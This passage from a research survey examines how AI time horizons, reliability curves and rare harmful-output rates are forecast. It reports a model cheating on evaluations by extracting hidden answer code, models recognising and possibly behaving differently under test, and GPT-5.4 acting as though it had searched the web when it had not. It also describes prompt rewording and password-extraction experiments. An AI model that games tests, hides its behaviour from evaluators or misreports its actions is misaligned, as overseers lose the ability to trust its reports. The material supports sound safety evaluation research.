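so each extra unit of ability multiplies the time horizon by 40. In late 2025, they projected their trend three years ahead, to October 2028. The 95% interval for the trend was 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, a difference of 0.66 units after three years. The interval for the time horizon ran from 2.6 to 30 weeks, a factor of more than 11. It appears to reflect only the uncertainty in the trend. The uncertainty in the formula would make it wider, since the forecast lies far above the systems used to fit it.

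*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses similar chains of links. It tested six approaches, four of which first predict an intermediate measure of ability with a straight line and then convert it to a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. The best-performing approach started from release dates and used an intermediate measure that combines several benchmarks. The paper forecast that by early 2026 AI agents would solve 55% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified with ordinary effort to improve their performance, and 85% with more effort. The odds of success in these two forecasts differ by a factor of almost five, so a link fitted at one level of effort can be badly wrong at the other.

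### Linking training compute to scores

Forecasters can plan further ahead if they link scores to training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because developers decide on compute before they know the result. But Costa's seven systems with both a compute estimate and a time horizon are not a random sample. Of the 62 systems in the audit, the 35 with openly available weights all had compute estimates but no time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but 19, including all those from 2026, had no compute estimate. A link from compute to time horizon would therefore be estimated from a few older closed systems and could not be checked on the newest ones.

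The measurements also come from few sources. METR produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, apparently the 50% and 80% time horizons of the same 26 systems. Any error in METR's tasks could affect all of these results, so they are not 52 independent checks.

Benchmarks of open models provide far more data. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 5,000 existing results and evaluated more than 2,000 further models. They estimated the 0.98 quantile of scores for each amount of compute to find what score a developer could reach with it. Models with the same pretrained base can score very differently depending on later training, so an average would understate what is possible, and the single best score might be an outlier.

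Their curve is

0.98 quantile = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *βz*)))

where *z* is the base-10 logarithm of compute. The score starts near *y*₀, rises with compute and levels off at *y*₀ + *L*, so the data can put the ceiling below 100%. To fit a high quantile instead of an average, Zhang and colleagues used a penalty that is 49 times as large for each point by which the curve is too low as for each point by which it is too high. For 10²⁴ calculations, the fitted quantile was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and 42% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

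The curve was fitted to models from one period and tested on models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Only 2% of models should be above the curve, so an error of that size allows the true share above it to be anything from zero to 4%. The average error across all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute.

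The curve failed most clearly on mathematics, where later models exceeded it too often. A separate analysis estimated the 0.98 quantile of scores for models with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). From the start to the end of the data, this quantile rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH questions and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Better training methods had changed the relation between size and score, so a link fitted to early models would have failed no matter how many of them it used. Zhang and colleagues suggest refitting the curve when too many new models exceed it.

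Their tests also covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so the results support using the curve for a new model trained with compute in that range, but not for one trained with ten times more compute than any model in the sample.

Zhang and colleagues also used a logistic link to look for contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. They predicted scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from scores on the older MATH-500 test, and checked whether models released after the competition did better than the link predicted. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). The check can't detect contamination that raises both scores in line with the link.

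### Good rankings and poor magnitudes

A proxy can put systems in the right order without showing how far apart they are. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models predicted each piece of text in worked solutions to difficult problems. They combined 80 such measures to rank 18 models on benchmarks left out of the fit. The average rank correlation with the models' real scores was 0.81, versus 0.36 for a standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary web text.

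The ranking formula was trained only on which of two models scored higher, so scores of 40%, 41% and 90% would produce the same formula as scores of 40%, 89% and 90%. A ranking is enough for a developer choosing between models, but a forecaster who wants to know when a score will pass 95% also needs a way to convert the proxy into a score.

In a separate experiment, Patel and colleagues fitted such links to the first 80,000 training steps of one model, OLMo-3-7B, and predicted its scores after 1.4 million steps. The average error across ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points with their proxies, 5.9 with the web-text measure and 5.5 with compute. But their proxies gave the smallest error on only five of the ten. On OpenBookQA, the prediction from their proxies was off by 6.9 points, while the one from compute was almost exactly right.

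On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, all three curves explained more than 90% of the variation in the early data, but their errors at the end of training were 0.3, 9.4 and 10.5 points. A good fit to early scores therefore did not show which curve would predict later scores accurately. All these forecasts concern a single training run, so it is unclear whether the same proxies would work for a larger model.

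## From a 50% time horizon to high reliability

METR's headline time horizons describe tasks that an AI system completes half the time, but many uses require much higher success rates. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates above 98%. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% standard does not address reliable performance at all, and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. A forecaster can still calculate a horizon for those rates, but the result depends mostly on the curve she chooses.

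### METR's logistic curve

METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They time skilled people on a set of tasks, let an AI system attempt each task several times, and fit a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person. METR estimates *h* and *β* separately for each AI system. The 50% horizon is *h*, the task length at which the system's success rate is 50%. The slope *β* sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 2^*β*.

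Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

horizon = *h* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/*β*)

The fraction (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/4 at a success rate of 80% and 1/99 at 99%.

### One AI system, three curves

METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on its original suite, which it has since replaced. The first horizon is 10.7 times the second, which makes *β* about 0.58. The 99% horizon is then 289 × (1/99)^1.71 minutes, or about 7 seconds.

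A Weibull curve, which engineers use to model how long parts last, can pass through the same two points:

success rate = e^(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*)

A simpler curve assumes that the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Its success rate on a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the 50% horizon. Since *h* is the only parameter, matching the curve to the measured 50% horizon leaves no way to adjust its 80% horizon.

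| Success rate | Logistic | Weibull | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 27 min | 27 min | 93 min |
| 90% | 6.7 min | 5.6 min | 44 min |
| 95% | 1.9 min | 1.2 min | 21 min |
| 99% | 7 s | 2.5 s | 4.2 min |
| 99.9% | 0.13 s | 0.02 s | 25 s |

The constant failure rate gives the longest 99% horizon, but its 80% horizon is more than three times METR's figure. The logistic and Weibull curves both match METR's 50% and 80% horizons, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 2.7. The Cauchy curve, an alternative METR has tried, has thicker tails and would put the 99% horizon below a billionth of a billionth of a second if it passed through the same two points.

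METR reads the 80% horizon off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so it is not a separate measurement. METR points out that better performance on very long tasks can therefore lower the 80% horizon. The effect is stronger at 99%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The logistic curve through those points has a 99% horizon of 29 seconds, four times that of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 had the longer horizon at both 50% and 80%, so its shorter 99% horizon comes entirely from its curve's shallower slope.

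METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current results). This similarity is fairly weak evidence, since both trends come from the same fitted curves. If METR is right, the 99% horizon follows the 50% horizon after a fixed delay. Given the ratios in the table and the 131-day doubling time from METR's version 1.1, the delay would be 4.1 years under the logistic curve, 4.6 years under the Weibull curve and 2.2 years under a constant failure rate.

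### Constant and falling failure rates

If an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task, its 50% horizon is its half-life. Ord had proposed a constant rate as the simplest starting point, but he abandoned that assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because of an analysis by Hamilton (2026), who refitted METR's data with Weibull curves. In a Weibull curve, the failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Hamilton found values of *k* below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people.

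For a given 50% horizon, a lower *k* means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon and a lower one on shorter tasks. Suppose a person with a *k* of 0.37 and an AI agent with a *k* of 0.6 have the same 50% horizon. On tasks ten times as long as the horizon, the person succeeds 20% of the time and the agent 6%. On tasks a tenth as long as the horizon, the person succeeds 74% of the time and the agent 84%.

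Hamilton takes the falling failure rate as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work. The data don't establish this, because they show only whether an agent passed tasks of different lengths, not when it went wrong. A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even if the failure rate on each task is constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of the tasks of each length and 16 hours on the rest. It passes 73% of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate would then imply that it passes 53% of two-hour tasks, but it passes 58%, so its failure rate appears to fall.

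Tasks of the same length do differ this much. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Hamilton acknowledges that length and difficulty are hard to separate in METR's data.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull and logistic curves. Each curve was the better fit for seven AI models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. The curves nearly coincide at success rates between 20% and 80%, but Hamilton found that their horizons differed by factors of 10 to 100 at the most extreme rates. Ord puts the Weibull 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic one. These gaps are larger than the factor of 2.7 in the table, probably because Hamilton fitted each curve to all the tasks instead of forcing both through METR's 80% figure. Ord slightly prefers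 the Weibull because he finds its mechanism more plausible, but he concludes that nobody knows which curve is right and that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

### METR's checks of its own model

In March 2026, METR published a note on how far its results depend on modelling choices, after a mistake was found in its fitting procedure. The procedure had included regularisation, a penalty that in this case discouraged steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent AI systems by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons.

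The slope is also sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. When the logistic curve gives an easy task a 99.9% chance of success, a failure there counts heavily against the fit, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve. METR showed this by marking all of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts at tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successful. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. By the formula above, its 99% horizon would rise from about 19 seconds to nearly 4 minutes.

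METR then fitted 11 alternatives, including a logistic curve capped at a 99.5% success rate, a logistic curve with the same slope for every AI system, Weibull and Cauchy curves, and several methods that assume no particular formula. The table shows how much these and other choices matter.

| Change | Effect on 50% horizon | Effect on 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable curves, recent systems | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
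| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others | larger changes, mostly lower for recent systems |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths, best systems | about 30% lower (0 to 60%) | about 20% higher (0 to 50%) |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours, recent systems | 10–15% lower | smaller change |

The third row concerns errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. These errors flatten the curve, much as noise in a proxy flattens a regression line. METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to lengths without noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the logistic curve's 50% horizon fell by 36% to 7 hours 38 minutes, while the 80% horizon rose by 9% to 1 hour 16 minutes. These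 changes would almost quadruple the 99% horizon, from 19 to 71 seconds. METR warns against relying on the exact figures, because adding a similar amount of noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the 50% horizon.

METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The logistic curve with a shared slope did best. Under that curve, every system's 99% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so GPT-5, which trails Claude Opus 4.5 at 50%, must also trail it at 99%. But the Weibull curve and most of the logistic versions predicted about equally well, so the test gives little evidence about which curve is right in the tail.

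METR concludes that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. Most systems did about as well on private tasks as on the whole suite. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the public tasks. Almost all of the difference came from the suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR attributes the scores to the model's strength at this kind of work. The confidence interval reflects this sensitivity to individual tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) reports a range of 5 to 66 hours for this model and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

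### Refits by outside analysts

*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) replaced the logistic curve with isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer. This reduced the average squared error in cross-validation from 0.121 to 0.112. But if Gulyas split tasks at random, similar tasks could have appeared in both the fitting and test data, which would favour a flexible method. METR guarded against this by leaving out whole task families, and it did not single out isotonic regression as predicting well.

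The isotonic fit gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 3.7 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, so its success rate falls much more steeply between those points than on METR's original curve. A logistic curve through the isotonic points would have a 99% horizon of 11 minutes, about 100 times the 7 seconds calculated earlier, even though the 50% horizons differ by less than a quarter. Some of the gap may come from METR's change of task suite.

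Another independent refit used a Bayesian model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes if defined for tasks of average difficulty, but only 0.8 minutes if defined for randomly chosen tasks, because the hardest tasks lower the success rate. METR's original estimate was about 15 minutes.

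METR staff replied that their curve is closer to the second meaning, because they fit it to all tasks at each length. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent systems. He suggested that the outside refit had treated errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed success rate with a human baseline, measuring the task length up to which an AI system succeeds more often than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Much of the difference could come from the geometry of the success curves. Both are straight lines on a graph of log-odds against the logarithm of task length, and when two lines are nearly parallel, a slight shift in one moves their crossing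 point a long way. If the human slope were 72% of the AI slope, each doubling of the 50% horizon would move the crossing point by 3.6 doublings, which is the ratio of the two reported doubling times. The human line is also uncertain because, according to METR, its testers often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

### Cheating and the scoring rule

All these refits use the same record of successes and failures, but the choice of what counts as a success can matter more than the choice of curve. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its usual agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

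| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas METR's alternative curves changed Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of only about 1.5. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It instead used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

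In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 long tasks. It solves 30 without cheating, fails 20 without cheating, and cheats on 50. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the analyst leaves those attempts out, and 80% if cheating counts as success. An analyst who leaves them out assumes that the agent would have solved 60% of those tasks honestly, which is too high if it cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution. Counting them all as failures is right for measuring how often the agent will deliver honest work, but too strict for measuring capability if it could have solved some of them honestly.

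Time horizons at high success rates are even more sensitive to this choice. If an agent cheats on 2% of tasks at every length and cheating counts as failure, its success rate can't exceed 98%, so it has no 99% horizon. METR believes that prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a change of wording could create or remove such a limit.

### Newer results and the data still needed

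METR has had too few long tasks for the newest AI systems. No task in version 1.1 of its suite takes people more than 30 hours, and METR calls any horizon above 16 hours on this suite unreliable. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five chosen tasks, including a constrained contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Such tests can inform a judgement about AI research ability, but five tasks are too few to estimate a success curve.

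On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI systems did worse on work that required judgement. For example, the systems designed evaluations, but METR staff considered none of them useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

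Even if that second-hand figure means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, we can infer little from it about high reliability. With the ratios from the Claude Opus 4.5 table, Astra's 99% horizon would be 56 seconds under the logistic curve, 21 seconds under the Weibull curve and 35 minutes under a constant failure rate.

Adding long tasks makes the 50% horizon estimate more precise. When METR more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more for version 1.1, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Long tasks can also help distinguish between curves. In the Claude Opus 4.5 example, the success rate on 100-hour tasks would be 14% under the logistic curve, 5% under the Weibull curve and practically zero under a constant failure rate. A test with about 60 independent tasks of that length would have an 80% chance of distinguishing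 the logistic curve from the Weibull. On one-minute tasks, those curves give 96.5% and 95.5%, so the same test would require about 2,300 tasks. But timing one person on each task would take 6,000 hours for the long set, compared with 38 hours for the short one.

Choosing a curve from data on long tasks still assumes that the curve holds for short ones. An agent might make random errors on 1% of all tasks, however easy, and these errors would be hard to detect from long tasks. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent ones.

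Measuring the 99% horizon directly would avoid the choice of curve. METR estimates that this would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than its whole version 1.1 suite contains. Repeating the same tasks would not replace this diversity, because an agent that always passes one task may always fail another of the same length. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could have errors in their instructions or scoring. If 2% were faulty, even a perfect AI system would score 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero.

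## Forecasting rare failures from small evaluations

A time horizon at 99% reliability corresponds to one failure in a hundred tasks. Safety teams often need to know about far rarer failures, because an AI model may answer billions of queries after release but only thousands in testing.

### The limit of counting

If a model passes all *n* of its independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. Showing at that confidence level that it fails less than once in 100 uses takes 299 tests without a failure. With no failures in 1,000 tests, the bound is about 0.3%, which still allows 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. OpenAI had five of its models write new replies to roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A failure with a true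 rate of 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once, but one with a tenth of that rate would probably not have appeared.

Counting also ignores how close the model came to failing. A query that produces a harmful reply one time in 20 usually passes a single test, so it is usually counted the same as a query that never produces one.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to forecast failures that no test has shown. Their method has five steps:

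1. For each test query, estimate the probability *p* that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour, for example by sampling many replies.
2. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share *S* of all queries that would exceed each one. For the highest of 1,000 scores, this is about 1 in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line, log *S* = *aψ* + *b*, to the ten points.
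5. Extend the line to the rarer queries expected in deployment.

The score rises with the probability and can take any value, so the extended line never gives a probability above 100%. Extreme value theory provides some support for a straight line, which corresponds to an exponential tail in the scores (the generalised Pareto tail with a shape parameter of zero).

To find the score *Q*(*n*) that one query in *n* exceeds, the analyst sets *S* to 1/*n*, so that log *S* = −log *n*. The line then gives −log *n* = *aQ*(*n*) + *b*, and therefore

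*Q*(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

The corresponding probability is e^(−e^(−*Q*(*n*))). The formula printed in the paper has −*b* in place of +*b*, apparently by mistake.

In an invented example, the riskiest query in 100 has a 1.1% chance of producing a harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 6.6% chance. The table extends the line through these two points.

| Top query in | −log *p* | Score | Probability of a harmful reply |
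|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.51 | −1.51 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 2.72 | −1.00 | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.64 | −0.49 | 19% |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 55% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries raises the score by 0.51. With *a* = −4.55 and *b* = −11.5, the printed formula gives the top query in 1,000 a 98% chance of a harmful reply, but the data show 6.6%.

The forecast depends on the choice of scale, as links between benchmarks do. On the logit scale, a line through the same two points gives 31% for the top query in 10,000 and 74% for the top query in 100,000. On the log *p* scale, the line gives 40% and an impossible 238%.

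Ten points also leave the slope very uncertain, with a standard error of about 45% of its value. If the analyst kept the 6.6% figure, a slope 45% steeper would lower the forecast for the top query in 100,000 from 37% to 26%, and one 45% shallower would raise it to 65%. Even a perfect line could not predict the worst query's probability exactly, because the queries that arrive are a random sample. In the example, the highest probability among 10,000 queries would lie between 12% and 43% nine times out of ten.

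### Worst query, frequency and total risk

Jones and colleagues use the line for three forecasts, including worst-query risk and behaviour frequency. Worst-query risk is the highest probability among *n* queries, which they forecast from *Q*(*n*). Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose probability exceeds a chosen level. In the example, one query in 500,000 would produce a harmful reply more than half the time, so a billion queries would include about 2,000 such queries.

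The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each query once. It can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. In the example, the worst single query in a deployment of 10,000 has a forecast probability of only 19%. But the top 1% of queries have an average probability of 3.3%, so those 100 queries would produce about 3.3 harmful replies on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 96%.

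### Results on 2024 models

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude models that Anthropic released in 2024. For each of 19 topics, they used an AI model to write 100,000 queries designed to obtain harmful information. They then used the results of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results of up to 90,000 others.

For comparison, they fitted a normal curve to all the scores and called this the log-normal method. That curve depends mostly on scores in the middle of the distribution, whereas the straight line uses only the ten highest. The table gives the average absolute error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

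| Forecast | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (factor of 50) | 2.4 (factor of 250) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 (factor of 6) | 3.7 (factor of 5,000) |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 (factor of 20) | 2.5 (factor of 300) |

The log-normal method did worst on behaviour frequency because a moderate error in a quantile can become a huge error in the chance of passing a threshold. It also underestimated the worst-query risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a developer deciding whether to release a model.

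The errors varied widely around the average. The straight line came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk in 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, and in 72% of all the worst-query tests. Since the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 on average. Some of these misses would matter little in practice, because many of the true probabilities were tiny. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other harmful reply.

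In a smaller experiment closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. The average error in the forecast of the worst-query risk fell to a factor of 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten). In some trials, no test query had more than a 50% chance of producing the keyword, but a deployment query did. The forecast exceeded 50% in three-quarters of these trials and would have failed to warn a developer in the rest.

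They also used multiple-choice questions to test whether instructions that set up a model for a particular job could lead it to choose power-seeking or self-protecting actions. On average, the straight line missed the highest probability by 5 percentage points and the log-normal method missed it by 12. When they averaged probabilities over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

### Why the line can be too high or too low

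The straight line underestimated the worst-query risk in only 34% of the harmful-information tests, so it usually overestimated the risk. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* explains one reason. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, but that score's true rarity varies from sample to sample and averages about 1 in 1,800 on a logarithmic scale. The line therefore makes high scores look too common. Assigning slightly different shares to the ten scores removes this bias but leaves the random error.

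The shape of the tail causes another error. The forecast is too high if high scores thin out faster than in an exponential tail, and too low if they thin out more slowly.

The forecast will also be too low if the test set lacks a rare, dangerous kind of query. Suppose one query in 5,000 uses an unusual trick that nearly always works. A test set of 1,000 queries has an 82% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 100,000 would contain about 20. If the test set contains none, its highest scores all come from ordinary queries, and the analyst could fit them perfectly without learning anything about the trick.

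On real conversations, the forecast was too low for all eleven models tested in the paper, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The queries were WildChat prompts marked as toxic, and the behaviour was starting a reply with an offensive word. In one case, chosen to show a large error, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the deployment set had only eight times as many prompts as the test set. Lowering these forecasts to correct for the overestimates in Jones and colleagues' tests would have increased the error.

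The researchers also tested correcting the forecast directly. In one experiment, a model was told never to reveal a password, and a rare kind of prompt was especially good at extracting it. The researchers fitted a linear correction to forecasts for some passwords and applied it to others, which reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. Fine-tuning the model to make its tail easier to forecast reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60.

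Fine-tuning risks making a forecast accurate by making the model as dangerous as predicted. Without safeguards against this, the highest probability of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method blocks changes that would raise a score. To check whether training had merely moved the leaks to later in the reply, the researchers also sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model in a harder version of the experiment. The original model had leaked the password in 388 of them, and the fine-tuned model leaked it in none.

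### Cheaper estimates for single queries

The tail fit requires an accurate probability for each of the top queries, and estimating these by simple sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to reduce the compute required. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies more often, then weight each of its harmful replies by the original model's probability of writing that reply divided by the altered copy's probability.

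Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the altered copy gives it half the time. Each harmful reply from the copy then gets a weight of 1/5,000, the ratio of the two probabilities. If 250 of the copy's 500 replies are harmful, the estimate is 250 × (1/5,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. If the analyst sampled 500 replies from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

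On tests of misuse and misalignment, the method matched the results of simple sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, but it requires access to the model's internal workings. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that doesn't need this access, although the analyst must specify how likely each possible prompt is. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates the probability of individual rare events and suggests using these estimates as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

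Angell and colleagues also showed how much testing a single reply can miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests and compared each model's most predictable reply with 10,000 random ones. The share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply rose from 1.6% to 74% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1.6% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. A test using only the most predictable replies would have rated these two models as equally safe.

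A further test used estimates from 30% of a set of reworded requests to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%, with good results. But the split was random, so different wordings of the same request probably appeared in both parts. The larger part was also only about 2.3 times the size of the smaller one, so the test provides little evidence about forecasts for deployments thousands of times larger.

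### What a tail fit cannot repair

A tail fit assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same source, so their results measure only the error from extrapolating to more queries. In the password experiment, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when the test set contained only the mildest kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* proves that, in a large enough deployment, two distributions that are almost the same overall can differ by any amount in their extremes.

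Users can also adapt to the model by repeating or rewording a request. Someone who repeats a query with a 1% chance of a harmful reply has a 63% chance of getting at least one in 100 attempts. Rewording can be far more effective. Angell and colleagues had an AI model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the most dangerous rewording. A forecast based on one wording per request would miss harmful replies that a persistent user could find.

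A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. In the invented example, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a 19% chance of producing a harmful reply in real use, but only 6.6% in testing. If testing lowers every score by the same amount, deployment would reach the risk forecast for 10,000 queries after 1,000. More test queries would not reveal this bias, because the model would behave better on those too.

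Tests are often easy to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to decide whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of records from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. In a separate check, reasoning about how the model was being overseen appeared in 62% to 76% of alignment tests and 0.12% of real conversations. These figures make it risky to assume that test results carry over to real use, although they do not measure how much the model's behaviour changed.

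### Predictions compared with real use

Williams and colleagues tried to make the test conditions more realistic. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. An automated judge then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they applied the same judge to its real conversations. On their three measures of test awareness, rates in the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

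The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The researchers made the forecasts for the three earlier releases in hindsight. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026 and revised them in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies.

| Type of misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
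|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time across all releases. For types of disallowed content, it was right for 92% of such changes, compared with 54% for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts.

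The simulation was less successful at predicting the rates themselves. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this partly reflects large, lasting differences between common and rare types of misbehaviour. For 11 of the 20 types, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rate better than GPT-5.2's rate did, but its average score was no better. It helped more among the 11 types whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, predicting 8 of them better than the old rates did.

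The largest error was in forecasting how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

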